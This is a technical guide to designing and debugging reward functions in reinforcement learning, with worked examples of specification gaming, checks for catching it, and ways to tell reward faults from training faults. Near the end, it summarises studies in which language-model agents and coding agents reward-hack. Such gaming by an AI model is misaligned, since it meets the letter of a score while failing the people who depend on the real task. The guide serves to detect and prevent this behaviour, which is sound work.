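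Some preferences don't fit into a weighted sum. Suppose a term rewards a car for the share of the route it completes. One car always stops halfway, and another reaches the destination on half its trips and doesn't start the others. Both get the same average reward from this term, whatever its weight, but Knox and colleagues would rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

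### Quitting early and standing still

Suppose a reward function subtracts 0.1 per step and 5 for a crash, which ends the episode. An agent with 100 steps left and no prospect of reaching the goal loses 10 by carrying on, but only 5 by crashing immediately. Discounting with γ = 0.99 lowers the loss from carrying on to about 6.3, which is still more than the loss from crashing.

Renna (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter*, observed this behaviour. A simulated gripper had 300 steps to move an object to a target on a cluttered surface, and the episode ended in failure if anything went out of bounds. In one experiment, the gripper received a reward of −1 on every step and +1 for success. With two of the three learning algorithms, it learned to fail as fast as it could, in about 8 steps with one and 6 with the other, and never completed the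 task. With the third, it turned on the spot until time ran out.

Renna had also tried a reward with no step cost, which paid 1 for success and −1 for failure. This produced the opposite fault: two algorithms learned to turn on the spot for all 300 steps, because an agent that doesn't try can't fail. Simple arithmetic predicts both results. (The 24 steps in the table are what one of Renna's agents needed in an easy, fixed arrangement.)

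| Behaviour | Return without step cost | Return with a cost of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed in 24 steps | 1 | −22 |
| Turn on the spot for 300 steps | 0 | −300 |
| Push something out of bounds in 6 steps | −1 | −6 |

With the step cost, failing in 6 steps scores higher than any success that takes more than 8. This is a specification failure that more training would not have fixed. Without the step cost, the reward ranks the outcomes correctly, but standing still is the best option for an agent that hasn't yet learned to succeed. A step cost of 0.001 and a failure penalty of 1 would give 0.98 for success, −0.3 for waiting and about −1 for failing. In general, the penalty for ending an episode in failure should be larger than the total penalty the agent could avoid by ending it, as in the furniture program of Yoon and colleagues.

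Another way to discourage early exits is to reward the agent for every step it survives. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Gymnasium's Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward, gets such a bonus on top of a reward for speed. Suppose the robot gets 1 point per step for surviving and 1 more for hopping, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still gets 1,000 points, while one that hops and falls over after 400 steps gets 800, so standing still is the better choice early in training.

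Two of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined scale the car's speed error differently, which changes what a stationary car earns. One gives 1 per step minus the error as a fraction of the desired speed, so a stationary car earns 0. The other divides the error by a fixed 40 km/h, so a stationary car that should be doing 30 km/h still earns 0.25 per step. The second reward's designers ended the episode if the car stopped without a reason, which limits what the car can earn by standing still.

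### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

A designer can catch many of these faults before training. Knox and colleagues propose comparing *trajectories*, meaning complete records of what happens in an episode. The designer ranks a handful from best to worst, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the returns match that order. This requires the reward formula, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten driving papers gave all four, and Knox and colleagues had to ask the other research teams for the missing details.

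All the trajectories should start from the same state, because potential-based shaping can otherwise change their ranking, as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

The table shows the results of the test for the furniture reward from the first section, $T + 0.5P - 4O - 4B$, with every piece inside the walls. The layouts are listed from best to worst, as most people would probably rank them.

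| Layout | $T$ | $P$ | $O$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven pieces, chair half under the desk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| All seven pieces, chair clear of the desk | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Chair missing | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.06 |
| All seven pieces, 30% of the wardrobe on the bed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bed only | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum ranks every layout correctly except the best one, which scores below an empty room. Exempting the chair and desk from the overlap penalty raises its score to 1.4. Further down the table, the room with the badly placed wardrobe beats the lone bed by only 0.06, so raising the overlap weight from 4 to 4.5 would reverse their order.

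Pairs of trajectories that differ in one detail, like the two positions of the chair, are especially useful because they isolate the term responsible. Knox and colleagues recommend the same comparison for bad behaviour that has already appeared, changing the trajectory just enough to remove the behaviour and checking whether the return goes down.

### Indifference points

A correct ranking doesn't show how much risk the agent will accept. To measure that, Knox and colleagues take a safe outcome B, such as leaving the car parked, and compare it with a gamble that ends either well (C, the car arrives) or badly (A, it crashes). Writing $G$ for the return, they solve

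$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

for $p$, the chance of success at which the gamble and the safe outcome have equal returns. This is the *indifference point*. In their example, crashing returns −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10, which gives $p$ = 0.25. A car that crashes on up to three trips out of four would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

The designer can also use the equation to find the return a crash needs. If the car should drive only when it has at least a 99% chance of arriving, that return has to be −1,490.

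Indifference points may also explain some of Renna's later results. In the longest experiment, the reward was 100 for success and -100 for failure, with smaller rewards for progress. One agent succeeded 73% of the time with three loose objects in the way, but only 22% of the time with five. Renna found that the agent turned on the spot whenever an object stood between it and the one it had to move. Without the progress rewards, the indifference point would be 50%, so not trying would be better whenever the chance of success was below 50%.

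Knox and colleagues could compare a car that crashes halfway with one that stays parked for nine of the ten driving rewards. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. The table shows three of those seven and one reward that passed.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
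| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The intersection reward has an indifference point of 0.83, or about five safe crossings per crash. Because the trips are so short, that equals one collision every 110 metres. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, the figure is about one per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the collision rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

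Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and distances, and they left out discounting, but most of the gaps are too wide for better figures to matter. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes are less of a concern. The others were mostly for simulators too, and a designer might choose a low crash penalty on purpose, because a car that faces a high one early in training may learn never to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

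### Running scripted policies

Calculations on paper rely on the code and the simulator working as the designer thinks. Running a few scripted policies in the simulator also checks this, and takes minutes. Useful scripts include ones that do nothing, go back and forth, leave out objects, or end the episode as soon as possible, and one that does the task properly if the designer can write it. The two hand-written policies on HumanoidBench, mentioned earlier, were a test of this kind.

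For example, suppose the robot arm from the first section starts with its hand 0.5 m from the object and the object 0.5 m from the goal. An arm that does nothing loses 0.75 per step, or 75 over an episode of 100 steps. Suppose also that the designer, to save computing time, ends the episode when the object falls off the table. A script that knocks it off after 10 steps loses only about 7.5. Delivering the object would still score far higher, at several hundred, but an arm that hasn't learned to deliver it scores better by knocking it off than by doing nothing. A penalty of more than 67.5 for the fall would remove that advantage.

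A script that moved back and forth would probably have exposed a fault in another of Renna's rewards. This reward added 1 or 2 points on each step that reduced the gripper's distances, and subtracted only 1 when neither distance shrank. One agent moved back and forth to collect these points and got a return of 404 without ever completing the task, while another agent that solved the task got 122.

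A random policy is also worth testing, because an untrained agent behaves much like one. Under Renna's reward without a step cost, random movement returned −0.98 on average and standing still returned 0. Early training would therefore push the agent towards standing still, long before it had seen a success.

### How experts choose the numbers

Few designers seem to do these calculations. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination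 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

More than half of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in some arrangements of food and water. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were close together, but only 47% worked when they were as far apart as possible. A designer should therefore calculate returns for the hardest case as well as a typical one.

Booth and colleagues traced the errors mainly to how people chose the numbers. Most participants (83%) assigned values according to how good they considered each state. Only 30% mentioned that the agent maximises a sum. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each value looks reasonable on its own.

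An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step, or 60 over the episode. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes to eat earns about 2.7 on the way there and about 10 from eating until thirst returns, then loses about 9 on the way back. It averages roughly 0.1 per step over the whole trip, even if it doesn't get thirsty before reaching the food.

Participants also tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest case, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is lenient, since the required margin was only four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Some cases were much clearer. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward averaged 28 such steps per episode,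 while their final reward averaged 0.2.

Computer experiments on the same task give stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, the correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These figures come from one small grid task and may not carry over to robots or layouts.

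Tuning rewards by trial and error is common. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. A ranking test compares the returns of fixed trajectories, which don't depend on the learning algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on it either. The test doesn't measure how quickly an algorithm will learn from the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the algorithm learn and is treated as one of its settings.

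### Scoring a reward against a ranking

Muslimani and colleagues turned the ranking test into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the score measures how well the reward's returns agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 to 1. The six furniture layouts form 15 pairs, and the reward misorders the five that include the tucked-in chair, which gives a score of 0.33. With the chair exempt from the overlap penalty, 14 pairs are in the right order and one is tied, which gives 0.97.

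Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between rewards for the food-and-water task, with and without the score. With it, their success at picking rewards that trained good policies rose by 41%, and they reported a lower mental workload. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extended this to people writing their own rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Those given the score as feedback wrote better rewards, again with less mental effort.

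The score needs enough comparisons to be reliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which generated rewards for a racing game, tested the score on a set of 400 comparisons and found that it predicted which trained agents would be preferred only once the set was large enough. The main experiments collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the score probably had little effect on them.

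A reward function with a high score can still make the most important error. Suppose a designer ranks 20 trajectories and the reward orders them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 19 of the 190 pairs are wrong and the score is 0.8, yet an agent that maximises this reward will choose the worst trajectory. Checking which trajectory has the highest return is safer than relying on the average agreement.

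None of these tests can catch an exploit that nobody has thought to list. Few designers would have listed a navigation agent that leaves the goal area to turn round and come back in, or a humanoid that walks with its waist twisted to 45°. Once training reveals such behaviour, a designer can add it to the list for the next version of the reward. CARD, one of the automated systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, similarly stores trajectories from earlier rounds and skips training on a new reward if it fails to score the successful ones above the failures. This saves computing time, but it protects only against failures that the system has already recorded and labelled as failures.

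## Detecting degenerate behaviour during and after training

An unforeseen exploit can only be detected once training has produced it. The designer can't detect it from the training reward, because an exploit raises that reward by definition, so other quantities have to be recorded too. The table lists six checks, roughly in the order a designer would run them, and a fault that each can reveal.

| Check | Example of a fault it reveals |
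|---|---|
| Log each reward term separately | The bicycle rides in circles: its progress term keeps growing while the task reward stays at zero |
| Log episode lengths and object counts | The gripper fails on purpose within 8 steps; the furniture program places only a bed |
| Track a held-out metric | The navigation agent loops around its goal: its reward rises while its success rate falls |
| Replay the policy without exploration noise | A robot seems to lift its foot, but only random ankle movements raise it |
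| Watch episodes | The care robot throws the person |
| Measure what video doesn't show | A robot presses far too hard on a patient's arm |

### Reward terms, episode lengths and object counts

The total reward can improve a lot without any progress on the task. In the robot arm example from the previous section, doing nothing for 100 steps returned −75. An arm that moves its hand to the object and waits there returns about −50, although the object hasn't moved. A plot of the total looks like steady learning, but separate plots of each term show the hand getting closer to the object while the object's distance to the goal and the success term stay flat. This pattern is normal early in training, but if it lasts, training may have converged on hovering.

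A reward term can also stay flat because the agent has no realistic way to learn it. In *iARCS* (2026), a language model writes and revises rewards for a program that generates furnished rooms. One reward required two night tables to stand equally far from the bed and exactly 1 m away. The program chooses real-valued coordinates, so it would almost never meet this condition by chance, and training could not reliably improve under it. The language model then simplified the reward so that it required only that one table stand on each side of the bed.

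A rising reward term shows only that the agent has learned to collect that term. When Bora tried to teach a humanoid to stand on one leg, each of seven changes improved the quantity it targeted, but the robot kept both feet on the ground.

There is little direct evidence on how much it helps to log each reward term separately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for systems in which language models write and revise rewards. Giving the model separate feedback on each reward term brought no clear benefit. But the test measured whether the model then wrote better rewards, and the same information may be more useful to a person looking for an exploit.

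Episode lengths reveal agents that quit early or continue until the time limit. The designer should plot their distribution, since the average can mislead. An average of 153 steps could mean that most episodes last about that long, or that half end after 6 steps and the other half run to a limit of 300.

For layout generators, logging the number of objects can help reveal whether the reward is being exploited. *iADD* (2026) fine-tunes a generator of furnished rooms with a reward for avoiding collisions. The reward adds up the depth of overlap over all pairs of objects, ignoring ceiling lamps and empty slots, and gives 1 if the total $P$ is 0 and $-P$ otherwise. A room with no furniture has no pairs, so it gets the maximum reward. *iADD* does not report that its generator emptied any rooms, but a designer who used this reward alone would need to log the object count to find out. Counting each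 type of furniture separately and recording its floor area also helps, because a generator can keep the total count up with murals or tiny tables.

### Keeping a metric out of training

Two policies can have the same training return but very different results. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trained an agent to clean up dirt on a small grid. With only the shaped reward, the final policy scored 23 on that reward and 0 on the true one. It delivered no dirt and twice used an action that covers dirt instead. A second agent, trained with an added constraint, also scored 23 on the shaped reward but scored 2 out of a possible 4 on the true one. The shaped reward therefore does not distinguish these two policies, though the figures cover only one final policy of each kind.

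The classic warning sign is a training return that rises while the held-out metric falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this sign misses exploits that are present from the start of training and exploits that raise the training score without changing the quality of the work. In both cases the held-out metric is flat, as it was for the cleaning agent, whose true reward stayed near zero for all 500 training episodes.

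Plotting the return and the success rate separately is safer than plotting the difference between them as a single warning sign, because the difference depends on their units. If the return runs from 0 to 1,000 and the success rate from 0 to 1, the difference is almost exactly the return.

A held-out metric also becomes somewhat less reliable when the designer uses it to choose among policies. If 40 policies each succeed half the time and each is tested on ten episodes, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will succeed eight times or more. Testing the winner on fresh episodes will correct for this luck, but not for a flaw in the metric that the winner exploits, so it helps to keep one measure that the designer never uses for selection.

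In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a judge compares a robot policy with its previous version after each round of training and decides which to keep. A "sealed" judge outside the loop checks these decisions. With a small vision-language model as the judge inside the loop, the system kept 3 of 15 new policies. The sealed judge rejected none of those three, but it certified two improvements that the model had discarded. The system was too conservative in this case, mostly because the model's comparisons ran out of budget before reaching a verdict.

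The metric has to be measured on the same set of tasks each time. Many training programs use a *curriculum*, which makes the task harder as the agent improves. Bora's program stored the difficulty level in the simulator and not with the saved policy, so when the next stage of training loaded the policy, the maximum commanded speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s and the terrain became easier. The rewards before and after that point were therefore measured on different tasks and could not be compared directly.

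### Replaying the policy without exploration noise

During training, many algorithms add random noise to the agent's actions so that it tries new things. Most logged statistics include the effects of this noise. In Bora's leg-lifting task, the logged foot heights were 61 to 69% of the target, but the foot didn't lift at all when Bora replayed the policy without the noise.

The noise shifted the ankle's target angle by about 40°, compared with about 6° at the hips. This tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. The height measure counted this as lifting, even though the foot was carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight.

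Logging more episodes would not have helped. If a score counts how often a height exceeds a threshold, and only noise ever takes it over, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the noise's effect. Bora recommends reporting such scores from replays without noise, and counting height only while the foot presses on the ground with less than 1 newton, a condition that a twitching ankle can't easily meet.

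### Watching episodes: the human study

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes the most direct test of what people notice in recordings. Two of its authors rated 257 video clips of policies trained on rewards that language models had written. They scored every clip for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). They knew the purpose of the study but not which system had produced each clip.

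The clearest result comes from HumanoidBench, whose walking and crawling tasks have a hand-written reward. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of that reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved forward. To rule out reinforcement learning as the cause, the study also ran two scripted policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

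The reward multiplies scores for posture, for speed towards 1 m/s and for small control effort, none of which specifies a gait. The benchmark separately reports average forward speed over an episode. This held-out metric might have revealed one of the scripts, since it should be close to zero for a robot that rocks in place, but a robot that hops backwards along the course could still do well on it.

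The study then calculated rank correlations between the completion ratings and each benchmark's own scores.

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm and simple objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gymnasium (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
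| Assistax (robots that care for patients) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two low correlations have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, people rated the clips far below the benchmark score because the score rewards upright forward movement that doesn't look like walking or crawling, so the video was the better guide. On Assistax, people rated the clips well above the benchmark score, but the score was the better guide. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but at that camera distance the raters often couldn't see whether the tool touched its target.

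The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it is weak evidence of what people in general consider natural. The raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips that both rated) and less well on naturalness (0.54 on 17 clips). The HumanoidBench result depends less on taste than the others, because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The Assistax result is the most uncertain, and its interval includes the possibility of no relation.

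A designer with thousands of clips may want a vision-language model to rate them. In this study, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were for poor and middling policies. For high-scoring policies, the model's average error rose to about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the human raters' average error stayed near 0.23. This matters because a policy that exploits the reward will usually be among the high scorers. The model had also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, while people noticed the problem and had the clips rendered again.

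If there is time to watch only a few episodes, the highest-return ones are a good choice, preferably from several training runs, because runs can differ as widely as the care robot's did.

### Forces, joint angles and other hidden quantities

One Assistax task is to scratch a patient's itch. A learned policy earned at least 75% of the task's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. In a video, a tool pressing this hard can look much like one resting on the skin.

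The reward already contained terms for contact force, but an episode has 1,000 steps, so a brief spike in force hardly affects the total unless the penalty for a single step is very large. This policy did score poorly on a separate Assistax reward designed to represent the patient's preferences.

The designer should therefore log the largest force in each episode as well as the average. The designer should also log the highest speed of any body the robot handles and the deepest overlap between two solid objects, because these would expose a policy that relies on the simulator's contact errors. It also helps to log the share of time each joint spends at a mechanical limit. This would have revealed the humanoid's twisted waist, even though the robot's other logs looked good.

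### A gate that averaged away a 59° miss

Bora's leg-lifting curriculum used a *gate*, a test that the policy must pass before the task gets harder. The robot was supposed to follow a sequence of poses, and the gate measured the robot's error in radians, averaged over ten joints and all time steps. If the average was below 0.25, the program raised the target lift height.

The gate passed a policy that missed the target for its main joint, the hip of the leg that should have been lifting, by 59° (1.03 radians). The logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07. A second condition, that the robot must not fall, didn't catch the problem because a robot that keeps both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

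The size of the miss that such a gate can let through is easy to derive. Let $n$ be the number of joints and $T$ the number of time steps. Suppose one joint is off target by $e^*$ for a share $\rho$ of the time steps, while no other error exceeds $\epsilon$. The large miss then contributes $\rho T e^*$ to the sum of all errors, and everything else contributes at most $nT\epsilon$. Dividing by the $nT$ measurements gives

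$$\bar e \le \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \epsilon.$$

A gate that requires $\bar e < \tau$ therefore passes every such policy with

$$e^* < \frac{n(\tau - \epsilon)}{\rho}.$$

With ten joints, a threshold of 0.25, and a miss that lasts for 30% of the motion, one joint can be off by up to 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, and still pass the gate if the other errors are negligible. Even if every other joint is off by 0.05 radians, the limit is still 6.7 radians. No joint on this robot could miss by that much, so the gate could not reject a failure of the most important joint. In Bora's case, the 59° miss would have added only about 0.03 to the average error.

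The clue in the log was that the curriculum advanced seven times at almost the maximum rate, because the policy passed the gate at every check. If no check ever fails, the gate gives no information about whether the agent has learned anything, so Bora suggests logging failed checks.

The proposed replacement takes the largest error among the joints the motion uses and averages it over episodes. It also tests the outcome by requiring the foot to be off the ground for long enough and to reach a minimum height. A gate can also be too strict. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but the hand-written motion achieved only about 30% at half height. Replaying that motion before training would have shown that the threshold might be out of reach.

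### A push test that ranked the pushes backwards

Even a careful measurement of a finished policy can mislead. Bora tested the humanoid's balance by resetting many simulated robots at once, waiting for a fixed time and then pushing all of them. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of the robots, while one of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%.

Walking is a cycle, and a robot standing on one foot is easier to topple than one standing on two. Because all the robots started together, the push reached all of them at nearly the same point in their step. If the step cycle lasts $P$ seconds and $p(\phi)$ is the chance of falling when the push arrives at point $\phi$, the test should estimate the average

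$$\bar p = \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(\phi)\,d\phi,$$

but it measured $p(\phi_0)$ for a single $\phi_0$. Adding robots makes this wrong number more precise.

The remedy is to push each robot at its own random time within a window. The window should ideally be a whole number of step cycles. If the cycle lasts 0.8 seconds and the window 1 second, for instance, pushes arrive twice as often in one quarter of the cycle as in the rest. Bora used a window of 1 second, slightly longer than a cycle, and got a sensible order:

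| Robots that fell | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1.0 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

Another summary had a simpler mistake. It was supposed to give the strongest push that the robot survived in every direction, but the code found the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. The result looked clean even though pushes from another direction toppled 38% of the robots.

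Both errors would distort a comparison between two rewards, though neither is an exploit, because training didn't cause them. Like Bora's other results, they come from one simulated robot and one training seed, but the averaging bound and the timing argument don't depend on that robot.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied how exploits depend on an agent's capability by varying the size of the model, the resolution of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher training reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively past a certain capability and the true reward fell sharply. A designer could not have foreseen this drop by testing only weaker agents.

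"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) includes tasks such as controlling a few self-driving cars in highway traffic, setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients. In the traffic task, the intended objective was a short total commute for all vehicles, but the training reward was their average speed. The agent learned to block the on-ramp, which can raise the average speed by keeping the highway clear. Suppose 40 cars are on the highway and 5 are waiting to join. If the 5 cars merge and everyone slows to 10 m/s, the average is 10 m/s. If they stand still and the other 40 drive at 15 m/s, the average rises to 13.3 m/s, but the 5 waiting cars never finish their commute.

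Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, repeated these three tasks with five training seeds each. The pandemic reward left out the political cost of decisions, and the insulin reward prioritised saving money on insulin. In all three tasks, the training reward correlated with the true reward when a sensible reference policy was in control. The table gives the median true reward, where higher (less negative) is better.

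| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the flawed reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

These results confirm the exploits but not the sudden drops, because the comparison does not vary the agents' capability. Researchers still use the three tasks as test beds, for example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses two of them.

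Recent tests of the capability claim mostly use language models as agents, and their results are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models of several sizes to act in small gridworlds. In one gridworld, where the agent was supposed to complete laps, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters both learned to move back and forth on a single tile to collect the reward for direction. They earned about 22 points of training reward and almost no true reward. In another, two of three training runs at 7 billion parameters reached a true reward of about 10 and a training reward of about 25. At 14 billion, the true reward was about 25 and the training reward about 40. The larger model still exploited the training reward, but it also earned more true reward.

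Two studies of coding agents differ on whether more capable models exploit rewards more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found something like a threshold: exploits became visible only in its larger models, at rates of 48% with 7 billion parameters and 65% with 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) found that models with more general ability tended to have a smaller gap between how well they did on the tests they could see and how well they met the real requirements, though even the strongest still had one. The *SpecBench* result may not carry over to robot policies, because a coding agent can read what its user wants, and a stronger model understands it better, while a robot policy usually has only the reward to guide it.

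For simulated control with hand-written rewards, the 2022 results remain the main evidence. The navigation agent that learned its loop only after about 300 million training steps is consistent with them, but it is a single case. It seems sensible to repeat all the checks after any increase in model size, training time or control precision, even if the reward hasn't changed.

### Automatic detectors

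Because a sudden change is hard to foresee, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also proposed treating the problem as anomaly detection, in which a program recognizes policies that behave abnormally. They offered several simple detectors as baselines.

A detector that compares a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same states can miss degenerate behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues show. In the insulin task, a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted one looks almost identical by this measure, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states the two policies visit would reveal the difference immediately.

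Unfamiliar behaviour isn't always an exploit, though. Opryshko and colleagues built two versions of a task in which an agent should push a box upwards and can also press a button for 5 extra points. Pressing the button repeatedly moves the box the wrong way in one version, but in the other the agent can collect the points and still push the box up. A detector that flagged every button press would raise false alarms in the second version.

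*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports much better results from a combination of six detectors. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78% of the alarms were correct and the detectors found 82% of the exploits. Exploits made up 21% of these episodes, so in every 100 episodes the system would catch about 17 exploits, miss about 4 and raise about 5 false alarms. The paper also reports that exploits appeared gradually in 67% of cases and suddenly in 24%, typically between episodes 200 and 800.

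There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The study covers 15 environments, 5 algorithms and 10 seeds, or 750 combinations, but only 15,247 episodes. That is about 20 per combination, which is hard to reconcile with an onset hundreds of episodes into training. The detectors themselves labelled most of the episodes, although the accuracy figures don't use those labels. The most useful detector compares the training reward with the true objective in each episode. A designer who can compute the true objective already has the best possible held-out metric and could plot it instead.

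## Deciding whether the reward or the training is at fault

A designer who finds degenerate behaviour has to decide whether to rewrite the reward, which won't help if the agent has simply failed to learn, or to train the agent for longer, which won't help if the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

To tell these cases apart, the designer can produce the intended behaviour with a script, a motion planner or a person at the controls, and compute its return under the training reward. If the degenerate policy has the higher return, the specification is at fault, and even perfect learning would not lead to the intended behaviour. If the intended behaviour has the higher return, the agent has failed to learn something the reward already favours. Two other faults can look similar, and each needs a different repair.

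| What the designer finds | Fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The degenerate policy scores higher than the intended behaviour | Specification | The reward |
| The intended behaviour scores higher, but the agent hasn't learned it | Optimisation | Exploration, the learning algorithm or the training time |
| No behaviour can meet the target | Impossible target | The target itself |
| The agent does the right thing in training and something else in new conditions, where the right thing still scores higher | Generalisation | The range of training conditions |

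The comparison is easy for the boat in CoastRunners because people play the game too. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat circled in a lagoon, knocked over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players. That was also more than a boat can score by completing the course normally, so the reward was at fault.

Published results often lack the figures for this comparison. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, eight clearly used shaping terms, but only three of those eight reported the return of the learned policies. If a car in one of the other five papers crashes often, a reader can't tell whether the reward favoured crashing or the agent had not yet learned to avoid it.

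### The comparison for the furniture program

Suppose the furniture program has finished training and places only the bed, which earns a return of 0.14. The designer furnishes the same room by hand, with all seven pieces and the chair halfway under the desk, and gets −0.6. The reward is at fault because it scores the furnished room below the one with only a bed. Exempting the chair and desk from the overlap penalty raises the furnished room's return to 1.4.

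The designer trains the program again, and it still places only the bed. The comparison is now 1.4 against 0.14, so the reward no longer explains the behaviour. A more likely explanation is that the program has to place furniture badly before it learns to place it well. If a half-trained program puts 20% of each new piece on top of another, a second piece earns 0.14 and incurs a penalty of 0.8. Trying to add one lowers the return by 0.66 on average, so the program learns to stop after the bed.

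A new reward term could make this worse. A bonus of 0.66 per piece would get the program to place more furniture, but it would also make it worthwhile to leave a piece overlapping another by 20% of its area. Keeping the reward and changing the training is safer. The designer could first train the program to imitate existing rooms, as Lu and colleagues did, or remove the option to stop early until the program has learned where furniture can go.

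A hand-made room shows only that the intended behaviour can earn at least that room's score. If the designer draws the room carelessly, with 35% of the bookcase through the wall, it scores 0.0, less than the lone bed, and the designer would wrongly blame the reward. So it is worth trying to improve the example's score before rewriting the reward. Even if the example scores higher than the lone bed, the reward could still have another fault, because some third policy might outscore both.

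Both returns should use the same code, starting states and discount factor as training. The discount factor alone can reverse the result, since it favours quick behaviour, such as the care robot's throw, over a slower, careful transfer.

### Why the agent is stuck

If the intended behaviour scores higher than the learned behaviour, the designer can check whether the agent ever came across it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) compares the average return of the learned policy with that of the best 5% of episodes from training. If both are low, the agent never found good behaviour and needs better exploration. If the best episodes are much better than the policy, the agent found good behaviour but didn't learn to repeat it, which points to a problem with the learning algorithm or the network.

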